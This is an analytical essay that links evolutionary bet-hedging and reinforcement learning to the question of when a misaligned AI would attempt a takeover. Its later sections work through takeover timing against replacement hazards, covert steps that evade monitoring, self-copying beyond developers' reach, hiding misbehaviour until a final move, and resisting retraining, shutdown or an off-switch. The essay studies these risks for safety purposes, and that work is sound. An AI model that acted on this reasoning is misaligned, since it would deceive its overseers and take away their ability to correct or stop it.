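The investors who ended up with the wealth in Blume and Easley's market only had to behave as if they valued growth, whether or not they did. Natural selection can favour caution in the same way, even in plants. If a similar process acts on AI systems, they could become cautious without anyone intending it. Whether that is likely depends on how evolution penalises risk, and on whether training and selecting AI models penalises it too.

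### Why the steady lineage wins

Suppose good and bad years are equally common for an annual plant. A specialist leaves 4 offspring in a good year and an average of 0.5 in a bad one, while a generalist leaves 1.8 every year. The specialist's *arithmetic mean*, or ordinary average, is 2.25. But a lineage multiplies each generation, so a good year and a bad year together multiply the number of specialists by 4 × 0.5, or 2. The specialist's *geometric mean* is the steady yearly factor that would have the same effect, which is √2, or about 1.41. Both of the generalist's means are 1.8.

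After ten good years and ten bad ones, a single specialist has 1,024 descendants and a single generalist has about 127,000. If the two types started out equally common, specialists then make up less than 1% of the plants. Luck can delay this result. A specialist lineage is ahead after 20 years if at least 13 of those years were good, which has a 13% chance. After 100 years, its chance of being ahead is about 1%.

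The specialist's *expected* number of descendants after 20 years is still far higher, at about 11 million. But *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* points out that the case for the geometric mean is stronger in biology than in finance, where it depends on an investor's preferences. In a large, well-mixed population, the type with the highest geometric mean eventually takes over, regardless of preferences.

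Starrfelt and Kokko's review of the theory, *Bet-hedging* (2012), explains the penalty on variance another way. A type's share of the population cannot exceed 100%. If specialists make up 99% of the plants, a good year raises their share by about half a percentage point and a bad year lowers it by 2.5 points. If they make up only 1%, a good year takes them to 2.2% and a bad year to 0.3%, so their expected share rises even though they will almost certainly die out eventually. Risk-takers can therefore do well on average while they are rare.

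Biologists call a strategy *bet-hedging* if it lowers the average number of offspring to reduce variation between generations. *Hedging one's evolutionary bets, revisited*, by Philippi and Seger, traces the name to the biologist Montgomery Slatkin's commentary on a model by John Gillespie. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* stresses that the sacrifice is essential to the definition, because if playing it safe also gives an individual the most expected offspring, it is already the individual's best strategy and bet-hedging is not needed to explain it.

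### Playing safe and spreading out

A lineage can hedge in two ways. In *conservative* bet-hedging, every individual avoids risk, as the generalist does. In *diversified* bet-hedging, individuals take different risks, so no single kind of year ruins them all. Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate both with Seger and Brockmann's 1987 example, in which wet and dry years are equally common.

| Type of plant | Seeds in a dry year | Seeds in a wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
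|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 100 | 58 | 79.0 | 76.2 |
| Wet-year specialist | 60 | 100 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| Generalist (conservative) | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Mixed (diversified) | 77.6 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 79.5 |

The generalist has the lowest arithmetic mean of the four but would replace either specialist, and the mixed type would replace all the others. Each of the mixed type's seeds has a 44% chance of growing into a dry-year specialist and otherwise becomes a wet-year specialist. Each plant takes almost as much risk as any other specialist, but the lineage does nearly as well in dry years as in wet ones. Starrfelt and Kokko regard the two kinds of hedging as ends of a continuum, since a strategy can combine them.

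Desert plants are the standard example of bet-hedging in nature. Their seeds can germinate after rain or stay dormant in the soil, and in 1966 the biologist Dan Cohen modelled how a lineage should divide them. In a simplified version, a seed that germinates leaves 4 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed always survives. If a fraction g germinates, the lineage multiplies by 1 + 3g in a good year and by 1 − g in a bad one. When good and bad years are equally common, the geometric mean of annual growth is highest at g = 1/3. A lineage whose seeds all germinate has a higher arithmetic mean (2 against 1.33) but dies out in the first bad year. Keeping some seeds dormant serves the same purpose as a Kelly gambler holding back some money.

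*Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* describes delayed germination as the classic case of bet-hedging, which earlier studies had clearly demonstrated in that desert's annuals. Other field evidence is harder to interpret. *The Bet-Hedging Strategies for Seedling Emergence of Calligonum mongolicum* reports that only about 40% of this desert shrub's seedlings emerged in the favourable conditions of spring, and another 7% in late summer or early autumn. This pattern would spread the risk from drought and shifting sand. But it spreads emergence within a single year, and staggered emergence alone does not show that the plant has fewer offspring on average as a result.

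Avoiding all risk can also be fatal. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* revisits an example in which offspring in a safe habitat multiply by 0.98 every year, while those in a risky habitat multiply by 1.2 with a probability of two-thirds and by 0.7 otherwise. A lineage that uses only the safe habitat has no variance in its growth, but it eventually dies out. The geometric mean growth rate is highest when about 80% of the offspring go to the risky habitat.

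### Risks that a lineage shares

The specialist with 4 or 0.5 offspring did badly because every member of its lineage had a bad year at the same time. If each plant instead had its own weather, with half the patches good and half bad every year, each would take the same gamble, but a large lineage would multiply by about 2.25 every year and easily outgrow the generalist. If three-quarters of the patches were good in some years and one-quarter in others, with both kinds of year equally common, the specialist lineage's geometric mean growth would be 2.07 per year, still above the generalist's 1.8.

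Starrfelt and Kokko give an approximation that covers all these cases when variation is fairly small:

geometric mean ≈ μ − ρσ² / (2μ)

Here μ is the mean number of offspring, σ² is the variance in an individual's number of offspring, and ρ is the correlation between the numbers for two members of the lineage in the same year. ρ is 1 if members share every risk, but if their risks are independent and the lineage is large, ρ is close to 0 and the penalty almost disappears.

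Small populations are an exception, because individual bad luck may not average out. Gillespie showed in 1974 that when risks are independent, selection favours the type with the highest value of μ − σ²/N, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an individual's number of offspring and N is the size of the population. Consider a frog that lays two eggs in a place where each nest has a 50% chance of flooding. She expects one surviving offspring whether she uses one nest or two, but the variance is 1 with one nest and 0.5 with two. In a population of 10, the lower variance is worth as much as an extra 0.05 expected offspring. In a population of 10,000 it is worth only 0.00005, so she would do better with one nest if building the second reduced her expected offspring by even a tiny amount more than that.

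McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, worked out how much more a shared risk of death counts than an individual one. If a catastrophe kills a proportion p of the lineage, selection treats each death as

−ln(1 − p) / p

deaths from independent causes. The factor is about 1.05 when a catastrophe kills 10% of the lineage, 1.5 when it kills 60% and 4.7 when it kills 99%. It is infinite when nobody survives.

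### Artificial agents that evolve attitudes to risk

*Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (Hintze, Olson and colleagues, 2013) tested the small-population effect in simulations. Each agent inherited a number χ between 0 and 1 and gambled once in its life. It received 1/χ with probability χ and nothing otherwise, so the average payoff was 1 for every value of χ. Agents then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and 1% of the offspring mutated to a random new value of χ.

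With no selection on risk, the average χ would have stayed at 0.5. In populations of 100, it reached 0.69 after 950 generations, averaged over 1,000 runs, so the agents had evolved to prefer safer gambles. In populations of 5,000 or 10,000, this preference was weak or absent. Gillespie's formula predicts this pattern. A strategy with χ = 0.1 has a variance of 9, which reduces its fitness by 9% in a population of 100 but by only 0.09% in a population of 10,000.

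Caution also evolved when Hintze and colleagues divided a population of 16,384 agents into 128 groups of 128, regardless of how many agents moved between groups. It faded when they gave every agent a guaranteed income on top of the gamble or let agents gamble many times in a lifetime. Even in small populations, some agents remained extremely risk-prone. These results support only the conclusion that selection can produce caution about rare gambles with very high stakes.

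The rule for who reproduces can matter more than population size. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* (Kolodny and Stern, 2017) simulated cautious agents, which always received a payoff of 10, and risk-takers, which received 5 or 15 with equal probability. When agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, the cautious type took over in only 53% to 56% of runs. When only the top 10% reproduced, risk-takers nearly always took over, because about half of them had received 15 and filled all the places. When the top 75% reproduced, every cautious agent reproduced and caution had the advantage.

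Strict selection does not always favour risk. Kolodny and Stern also let only the top 20% reproduce in a case where cautious agents received 10, while risk-takers had a 10% chance of receiving 25 and otherwise received 8.3. The cautious type won nearly every time, because too few risk-takers received 25 to fill the top 20%, and the cautious agents' 10 beat the 8.3 that most risk-takers received.

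Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, found that risk-seeking strategies tended to win when 1,000 strategies competed in each of 10,000 simulated environments. The simulated agents sometimes chose the worse of two gambles by mistake, but did so less often when the gambles seemed further apart in value. The risk-seeking agents' convex utility curves exaggerated differences between large rewards, which helped them choose accurately. The model also based reproduction on expected payoffs, so a strategy could not die out through bad luck. The result is therefore better evidence that exaggerating differences can help error-prone agents than that evolution rewards variance.

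### What gradient descent favours

AI developers train a model by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. In reinforcement learning, each adjustment is meant to raise the average reward. Unlike an evolving population, the model has a single set of weights that doesn't reproduce. But it gives each possible response some probability, and training makes some responses more likely and others less.

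Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat pairs of prompts and responses as the population. They showed that training then obeys the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. When each pair's traits are fixed, it reads

change in a trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

where s measures how strongly a pair shows the trait and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies the pair's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive if ω and s tend to be high together. A trait can therefore spread even if nobody rewards it, as long as it tends to accompany responses that earn rewards. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, and rewarded only correct answers. The formula closely tracked changes in how far wrong hints swayed the model.

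Caution could spread in this way if cautious responses happened to earn more reward. But the Price equation holds for any process that shifts probability, so we can't tell from it whether variance itself makes a response less likely to spread. That depends on how rewards change probabilities. In one standard rule, each update multiplies an option's probability by e raised to the power of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) relates this rule to reinforcement learning.

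Suppose the specialist and the generalist are two possible responses, and the reward for each is its number of offspring. After ten good rounds and ten bad ones, the rule has multiplied the specialist's probability by e^45 and the generalist's by e^36, before rescaling. If they started equally likely, the specialist is about 8,100 times as likely as the generalist. Under natural selection, with the same numbers, the generalist became about 124 times as common as the specialist.

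Training and evolution give different results because a reward in training acts like the logarithm of a number of offspring. Offspring numbers multiply across generations, but rewards add, so training favors the response with the higher arithmetic mean reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives a continuous version of this rule, in which a policy gains probability at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. Ordinary gradient descent distorts this process but still concentrates probability on the policies with the highest reward.

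There is therefore no general reason to expect gradient descent on average reward to produce bet-hedging, although learning from a limited number of trials can produce caution for other reasons. Developers could deliberately recreate evolution's penalty on variance by rewarding the logarithm of the model's gains.

### When developers choose between models

Selection among whole models looks more like evolution. Developers run more copies of a successful model, build successors from it and withdraw models that cause trouble. Copies inherit the weights exactly, and successors may inherit weights, training data or methods. Customers' needs, rival products, laws and safety tests change from one round of selection to the next.

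A bad year does less lasting harm to an AI model than to a plant lineage, however. A lineage that shrinks to a tenth of its size takes several generations to grow back, whereas a developer can run a model on as many computers as before as soon as demand returns. Only withdrawal resembles extinction, so this kind of selection mainly penalises failures serious enough to make developers abandon a model and its descendants. AI models have also been through few rounds of selection, and a few rounds don't reliably favour the generalist. After five years, the specialist plant still has a 19% chance of being ahead.

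Developers may even select for risk-taking. Suppose a company trains 20 candidate models and releases the one with the best test score. Ten reliably score 10, and the other ten score 5 or 15 with equal probability. One of the erratic models will win 99.9% of the time. If the company instead discarded only the worst few candidates, it would favour the reliable models. Erratic test scores need not reflect a willingness to gamble for power, but the example shows why we cannot assume that competition between models favours cautious ones.

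Selection also acts only on behaviour that occurs. In a simplified model that Soubki and colleagues studied, a trait that no response displayed could not become more or less common. If no earlier AI model has had a realistic chance to seize lasting control, developers cannot have selected against the ones that would have tried. Any caution about such an attempt would have to carry over from smaller risks, and behaviour towards those is a poor guide to choices about very large ones.

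Similar behaviour can have different causes too. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts an AI's motivations from which ones would lead to behaviour that gets them selected. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that motivations which produce nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes later. One AI might avoid theft because it dislikes risk, and another because it expects developers to catch it. Both would survive selection, but the second might steal once it was less likely to be caught. The follow-up adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection could change its motivations.

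### Could a few copies gamble for the rest?

Under McNamara and colleagues' formula, long-run selection would penalise without limit any risk of developers withdrawing every copy of a model at once. An error that ended only one copy's task would carry no penalty beyond the loss itself. But the formula predicts which lineages last, and it gives no copy a reason to be careful if its own goal favours a gamble.

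A lineage can also gain by having only some of its members take a shared risk. McNamara and colleagues imagine travellers who can go by car, where each dies independently with probability μ, or by plane, where everyone on board dies together with probability λ. If the plane is safer, the lineage grows fastest when a proportion 1 − λ/μ of its members fly. For example, if the plane is half as dangerous as the car, half the members should fly, even though each would be safer on the plane.

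AI copies could also divide up risks without communicating. Language models usually choose their responses partly at random, so 1% of copies with the same weights could gamble while the rest play safe, much as the mixed plant produces two kinds of seedling. Someone who tested 100 copies would have a 37% chance of seeing no gamble. But the copies would need a goal they could advance together, because a copy that cared mainly about its own survival would have no reason to sacrifice itself.

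The arrangement also works only if the cautious copies survive when the copies that take risks fail. Dormant seeds are safe underground when the seedlings die. If a failed crop could also destroy the dormant seeds, the lineage in the simplified version of Cohen's model would do best to let none germinate. AI copies that one developer can shut down together are in much the same position, because one copy's failure could lead the developer to shut down the rest.

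That could change if the copies spread out. Starrfelt and Kokko describe dispersal as a form of diversified bet-hedging, because relatives in different places are less likely to be hit by the same disaster. Similarly, if an AI had quietly copied itself onto computers beyond its developers' reach, its copies would be less likely to fail together. A few of them could then attempt something bold at less risk to the others, so gradual accumulation could make decisive action more attractive.

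## The cost of waiting and the value of cooperating

An AI may want to spread copies of itself beyond its developers' reach before it tries anything bold, but it may not have time if they are about to replace it. It could then make a risky attempt early, whatever its attitude to risk, because its opportunity is about to disappear.

### How long to wait

Suppose an AI would have a 20% chance of success if it tried to seize control now, and a 30% chance if it tried in a year. The chance that its developers will replace it, retrain it or shut it down during that year is called the *hazard*. With a hazard of 20%, waiting gives an overall chance of success of 0.8 × 30%, or 24%, so the AI should wait. With a hazard of 40%, the overall chance is 18%, so it should act now. The two plans are equally good when the hazard is one third.

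Both plans end with the AI controlling everything or nothing, so any AI that prefers everything to nothing should pick the plan with the better odds, whatever its attitude to risk. A very risk-averse AI and a risk-seeking one would therefore choose the same time to strike. Risk attitude matters only once an AI has another option, such as a safe share of resources.

Impatience does matter. Let p₀ be the chance of success now, p₁ the chance in a year and h the hazard. If the AI values a success one year away at δ times a success today, it should wait when

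δ × (1 − h) × p₁ > p₀

An AI that discounts the future by 10% a year has a δ of 0.9, and its break-even hazard falls from 33% to 26%.

The AI can face the same choice every year. Suppose that its chance of success starts at 20% and rises by ten percentage points a year until it reaches 100%, and that the AI does not discount the future.

| Yearly hazard | Best time to act | Chance that the AI can still act then | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Overall chance of success |
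|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | After 8 years | 66% | 100% | 66% |
| 10% | After 7 years | 48% | 90% | 43% |
| 20% | After 2 years | 64% | 40% | 26% |
| 40% | Now | 100% | 20% | 20% |

An AI with a low hazard waits until it is almost sure to win, while one with a high hazard acts at once and usually fails. In this example, developers who replaced their models more often would cut each model's chance of taking over from 66% to 20%, but they would also face many more failed attempts. That could be worthwhile if failed attempts do little damage and people learn from them what to guard against. However, the figures are for a single model, and each replacement may face the same choice.

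### What could end the opportunity

One risk of waiting is that further training might change what the AI wants. For an AI that wants paperclips, being retrained to want staples is about as bad as being deleted, even if people think both goals are equally pointless.

It is unclear how likely such a change is. An AI that behaves well in training only to avoid suspicion would earn the same reward with almost any goal, so training puts no direct pressure on the goal either to change or to stay the same. The goal may still drift as a side effect of other changes. The AI might learn to steer its own training so that its goal survives, which researchers call *gradient hacking*. In an essay on when AI systems would seek power against people's wishes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an AI that can protect its goal in this way but cannot yet escape or take over. Training would give that AI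 no reason to hurry, but an AI that became able to attempt a takeover before it could protect its goal would have a strong reason to hurry.

Developers also withdraw models for reasons unrelated to the models' behavior, such as having a better model ready or running short of money. The AI can do little about this, so some hazard remains even if its goal is safe. A small hazard matters most when the AI is already likely to win. If it has a 95% chance of success now and would have 99% in a year, it should act now if the hazard over that year is above about 4%.

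Competition can lower an AI's chance of success while it waits. Carlsmith points out that the first superintelligent AI would arrive in a world that already had many slightly weaker AIs. Some of them would probably have worked on security and monitoring meant to contain it, and AIs at other companies would be improving quickly. If an AI expects its chance of success to fall from 20% to 15% over the next year, it should act now even if the hazard is zero. A misaligned AI with a large lead might also expect to lose it because people could use other capable AIs to work out how to build AIs that share human goals.

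The odds of a successful takeover may also improve with time. Christiano's *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes a future in which AI systems run factories, data centres and investment firms, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. Christiano thinks that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. An AI that expects such a future has a reason to wait. But the growing power would belong to AI systems as a group, so any one of them would benefit only if the others shared its goal or agreed to divide the gains.

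These calculations assume that the AI times its attempt well. The first AIs with any chance of taking over may be far below human level at some tasks, and may act too early through overconfidence or wait too long. An AI with even a 5% chance of disempowering everyone would seem to need a good understanding of the world, but it may still plan its timing poorly, because training may have given it little practice in weighing its present goal against the goals of its future selves.

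### Successors with similar goals

Replacement is less of a loss if the successor wants nearly the same things. Take the AI with a 40% hazard, and suppose that the only danger is replacement and that its successor would make the attempt with the same 30% chance of success. If the AI values its successor's victory half as much as its own, waiting is worth

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 0.5 × 30% = 24%

and it should wait after all. It would be enough for the successor's victory to be worth a little over a sixth of its own. In general, if a successor's victory is worth a fraction k of the AI's own, the effective hazard falls from h to h × (1 − k).

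The value of k could be high if developers train each model much like the last. But two AIs with similar internal workings might want very different outcomes, and a successor that has come to share human goals would not make the attempt. An AI could also want power specifically for itself. Carlsmith notes that this could be true even of copies with identical weights, like clones of a selfish person. Such an AI would lose everything by being replaced, so its k is zero.

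Waiting also gives training time to change the AI's values. Suppose each round of training preserves 90% of what the AI values, as judged by the AI just before that round. If these losses compound, ten rounds would preserve only about 35% of what the original AI valued. The original might plan to accept three rounds and then act. But by then its goal would be slightly different, and by that standard the next round would again lose only 10%, so it might accept that round too. An AI that foresaw this and could not bind its future self might act before the first round.

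### The risk of covert steps

Waiting improves the AI's odds only if the AI gains skill or resources in the meantime, or if people come to depend on it more. If it gains resources covertly, each step could expose it. With an independent 1% risk of exposure per step, the AI has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps undetected. To have a 90% chance, it would need to keep the risk to about 0.1% per step.

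Suppose 100 such steps would raise its chance of a successful seizure from 20% to 50%. Its overall chance would then be 0.37 × 50%, or about 18%, which is worse than acting immediately. It would do better to spend a year doing its assigned work well, with a 20% hazard, and then make an attempt with a 30% chance of success. In this case, the best plan for a misaligned AI is to avoid detectable misbehaviour until the final move.

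The 37% figure assumes that the steps are independent. If the AI thinks its developers' monitoring is equally likely to miss its method completely or to catch 2% of its steps, the average risk is still 1% per step, but the chance of getting through all 100 rises to 57%. An AI that got through them should then be about 88% confident that the monitoring can't detect its method, which would make it more willing to continue.

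People may also discover a covert step long after the AI takes it. Christiano considers an AI that cares about the reward its developers finally record for its actions. It might flatter people, write code that fools a test, falsify logs or tamper with a server to hide what went wrong. If its developers later find out and lower the reward, the action was a mistake by the AI's own standards. The AI could rule out such a correction only by disempowering people completely.

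Christiano therefore thought it fairly likely that people would not see AIs move steadily from small offences to large ones. He found it unclear whether correcting some early misbehaviour would leave developers with an AI that had stopped misbehaving or one that avoided only the misbehaviour they would catch. The second kind of AI might do nothing suspicious for a long time and then attempt a complete takeover, because nothing smaller would benefit it.

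An AI with unusual values could instead promote them openly, by writing about them or mentioning them in conversations with millions of users. A small shift in what people want might be worth more to it than a slim chance of total control. But developers tend to retrain or replace an AI when they notice motives they didn't intend, so its influence may not last.

### What a rogue attempt has to beat

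An AI deciding whether to act also has to consider what it would get by cooperating. Carlsmith compares the AI's best "rogue" option, meaning its best way of seeking power against people's wishes, with its best alternative. Besides the chance of success, four things matter:

- *Satisfaction* (S) is how much the AI values its best option that does not involve going rogue.
- *Ambition* (A) is how much it values the power it would have after succeeding.
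- *Inhibition* (I) is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, such as lying or killing.
- *Failure aversion* concerns how bad a failed attempt would be. Let F be the value of that outcome.

Carlsmith describes the framework in words, but we can write it as a formula. With a probability of success p, the AI goes rogue when

p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > S

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company by hacking its payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she did, she would have to live abroad under a false identity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values that life at 100, her present job at 60 and getting caught at 0, and that her dislike of lying and stealing takes 10 off the value of success. Attempting the theft then has an expected value of 45, which is less than the value of her job, so she doesn't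 try. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 67%. If she valued her job at 40, the threshold would drop to 44% and she would steal. If she still valued her job at 60 but getting caught at −50, the threshold would rise to 79%.

An AI that cares about the wider world can lose more than its own future if it tries to take power and fails, because people might respond by restricting other AIs that share its goal. The AI's time horizon matters too. Carlsmith points out that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into more computers, even if the extra computing capacity would help.

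Carlsmith argues that classic accounts of AI risk avoid most of these complications by assuming that the AI can take over very easily and in many ways. If the AI is almost certain to succeed, its aversion to failure hardly matters. If there are many routes to power, it can probably find one that doesn't conflict with its inhibitions. The attempt is then worthwhile even if the AI sees only a slight advantage in having taken over. If success isn't assumed to be easy, Thorstad's distinction matters, because an AI may find power useful and still not try to seize it. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would be able to take over easily if progress were very fast, but does not think this is obvious.

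The AI's best alternative to acting now may include cooperating and making an attempt later. An AI with a 20% chance of success today might behave well even if its developers gave it very little, because waiting a year would raise its overall chance to 24%. Its developers could not tell from its cooperation whether it was satisfied or waiting for better odds.

### Would lawful trade pay better?

Even an AI with goals very different from ours might do well by obeying the law. If it wanted paperclips, for example, it could earn money, invest it and buy them. A violent seizure of power would use up resources that the AI could have put toward its goals, and it might fail. Preparing for one is also risky, since every ally could reveal the plan. If many AIs of similar ability exist, one that wanted the whole world would have to defeat the others as well as humanity.

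On this view, the benefits of a takeover may shrink as it becomes easier. If AIs lawfully came to own 99.999% of the world's wealth, they would gain little by taking the rest. Similarly, the United States could probably seize everything its smallest town owns, but the property wouldn't be worth the trouble.

The earlier comparison between a safe share and an attempt on everything left out the damage from fighting. Suppose a seizure would destroy 10% of all resources. A risk-neutral AI that could lawfully own 60% of the world would attempt it only if its chance of success were above 67%. If it could own 95%, it would not try even if success were certain, because it would end up with only 90%. But if it could never own more than 1%, it would need only a 1.1% chance of success. The argument for trade is therefore strongest for an AI that is already rich or can count on becoming rich.

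There are several reasons to doubt that trade would always win:

- The destruction might not matter much. An AI that could rebuild industry by itself, and that planned to use the resources of other planets and stars, might accept a delay of fifty years.
- What people own may understate what they stand in the way of. An AI that wanted to turn the whole Earth into computers would gain far more by removing people than the market value of their property.
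- People with very little wealth could still build a rival AI with different goals, so leaving them free would involve some risk.
- An AI's property rights would depend on whoever could enforce them. A government might tax or confiscate the wealth of AIs that had quickly come to own most of the economy.

Defenders of trade can answer that dismantling the Earth is far off, and that governments could give AIs secure legal rights before then. The last of the four objections is the most serious for the near future, because a promise of wealth will restrain an AI only if the AI believes people will keep the promise.

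### Why a good bargain may not hold

Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon imagines two sides dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each side, and both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. Because both sides lose by fighting, such splits always exist if the sides agree on the odds, are risk-neutral or risk-averse, and can divide what they are fighting over. Risk aversion widens the range of splits both would accept.

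Even a liking for risk doesn't make war the best option. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that two risk-seeking states could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid its costs. But the loser of the lottery might refuse to hand anything over.

One of Fearon's two main reasons why rational sides might still fight is that they may disagree about who would win. Each side has private information about its own strength and an incentive to exaggerate it. An AI might be unable to prove its strength without revealing its plan, which would help people block the plan. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, adds that people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do, and that neither side could learn from an earlier war between AIs and humans, because there hasn't been one.

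The other reason is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer some bargain to war but at least one can't trust the other to keep it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on a truce. In the $100 example, suppose that whichever side attacks first wins 75% of the time. Attacking first is then worth $55, so each side would need at least $55 to keep the peace, and there is only $100 to share. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first alone explains many wars, since states have lived in peace for years with the same weapons. It more plausibly raises the risk of war by leaving fewer workable bargains.

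#### When power shifts quickly

A commitment problem also arises when one side is becoming stronger. Powell considers two sides that divide a fixed amount of resources every year. Fighting permanently destroys a fraction c of them, and the winner gets the rest. If the rising side's chance of winning is about to jump by Δ, and both sides are very patient, the declining side prefers to fight now when

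Δ × (1 − c) > c

The left side is what the declining side would lose through the shift in power, and the right side is what war would destroy.

Suppose people would have a 90% chance of defeating a group of AIs today but only a 50% chance next year, and war would destroy 20% of all resources. Let everything produced in a year be worth 1, and let people discount the future by 10% a year, so that controlling everything forever is worth 10. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10, or 7.2, to people. If they wait, the most they can get this year is 1. From next year, the AIs can demand 40% of everything, which is what they could expect from fighting. That leaves people with 60%, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 6, or 6.4, to them. The AIs would like to promise people more to prevent an attack, but they would have no reason to keep that promise once they were stronger. People would therefore attack,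 although both sides would prefer a lasting bargain and neither is risk-seeking.

People have less reason to attack when the change is slower. If the AIs' chance of winning rose from 10% to 50% over ten years instead of one, people could keep everything for the first seven years, give the AIs a small share for the next three and give them 40% after that. Peace would be worth about 8.5 to people, so they would not attack. But if people were patient enough, the permanent loss would outweigh those good years, and they would prefer to fight now.

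Goldstein argues that quick shifts in power are especially likely with AI, because new abilities can appear suddenly and AI systems may help improve their successors. People might attack before the AIs became too strong, and AIs that expected this might attack even earlier. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities to reduce the danger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to states and argues that there is a significant risk of one state attacking another that is close to building superintelligent AI.

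Some bargains would themselves shift power. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself and an off-switch that people control. An AI that accepted an off-switch in return for future payments would lose its main means of enforcing them. In Powell's model, two states bargain over territory that also gives them military strength. They never fight if small concessions cause only small changes in power, but they may fight if one concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump. Accepting an off-switch could cause such a jump, so an AI might agree to many small restrictions and still resist an off-switch.

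#### When the AI is the declining side

An AI that faces replacement is losing power. Suppose its developers will shut it down in a year, after which people could break any promise to it without consequence. Suppose also that it has linear utility, the same 10% discount rate as before, and a probability p of winning a conflict that would destroy 20% of all resources. If a year of the world's production is worth 1, an attempt is worth p × 0.8 × 10, or 8p. If people gave the AI everything the world produced during its last year, it would still prefer to attack if its chance of winning were above 12.5%. If it expected 1% of that year's production, a chance above 0.125% would be enough.

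The AI in this example is risk-neutral and would accept a modest permanent share if it could be sure of receiving it. It is willing to attack at such poor odds because it faces a deadline and doesn't trust people's promises. Developers could change its decision without changing its attitude to risk by giving it a credible way to keep benefiting after it is replaced.

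## What reinforcement learning does to risk-taking

The AIs in these bargains already had a utility curve and a discount rate. A real AI acquires its attitudes to risk and delay through training, and developers seldom choose them. Much of that training is now reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

### What average reward leaves open

A reinforcement learning agent acts over an *episode*, such as one game or one coding task. Its *return* is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less:

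return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second and so on, and γ is the discount factor. Training aims to maximise the average return. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual version for language models, which maximises the average reward over prompts and the model's responses. An agent that did this perfectly would be risk-neutral about reward.

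This leaves open its attitude to money, computing capacity and influence. Suppose an AI manages $100 in a simulated market. It can keep the money or take a gamble that has a 60% chance of turning it into $200 and a 40% chance of losing it all. Its developers could score the result in several ways.

| Reward | Keeping $100 | Expected reward from the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for finishing with at least $50, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Keep |
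| 1 for finishing with at least $150, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Gamble |
| 1 per dollar | 100 | 120 | Gamble |
| Square root of the number of dollars | 10 | 8.5 | Keep |

The best policy in every row maximises expected reward. With the first reward, the AI should refuse a gamble that offers a 99% chance of winning a billion dollars and a 1% chance of losing everything. With the second, it should take the gamble however bad the odds. When a task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, the AI should maximise its chance of success, so how much money it should risk depends on how much success requires. An AI that trains on many such tasks could learn to be careful with money in some and reckless in others, without acquiring a general attitude to risking it.

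Developers may also unintentionally reward resources for their own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's final goals with things people want only as a means. A company that wants an AI to run a good shop might give it a point for each dollar of profit. If the AI came to value profit itself in proportion to the points, it would be risk-neutral about money. If the points stopped at a monthly target, the AI might instead learn something like the capped curve.

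The discount factor, γ, affects how patient an agent is. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one. A 1% chance at every step that the episode ends early, with no further reward, would have the same effect on expected return, so the agent learns to behave as though it faced that risk. But a step is one action, which might take a fraction of a second or an hour, so we can't tell from the discount factor alone how the agent would compare this year with next year.

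Developers also can't infer an agent's attitudes from its rising reward. In a small model of training, Soubki and colleagues kept the reward for each response fixed and changed only which responses displayed a certain trait. The trait changed differently from run to run, even though average reward followed the same path each time. Two training runs with identical reward curves could therefore leave one AI more cautious than the other.

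### Caution from mistakes and bad luck

Agents can also learn to be more cautious than the reward seems to require. In cliff walking, a standard teaching example, an agent moves across a grid with a cliff along one side. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route to the goal runs along the edge.

The agent usually makes the move it currently thinks best, but 10% of the time it moves at random so that it can discover alternatives. Two learning methods, *Q-learning* and *SARSA*, handle these random moves differently. After each move, both adjust their estimate of how good the move was towards a target:

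- Q-learning uses the reward plus γ times the value of the *best* next move.
- SARSA uses the reward plus γ times the value of the next move the agent *actually makes*.

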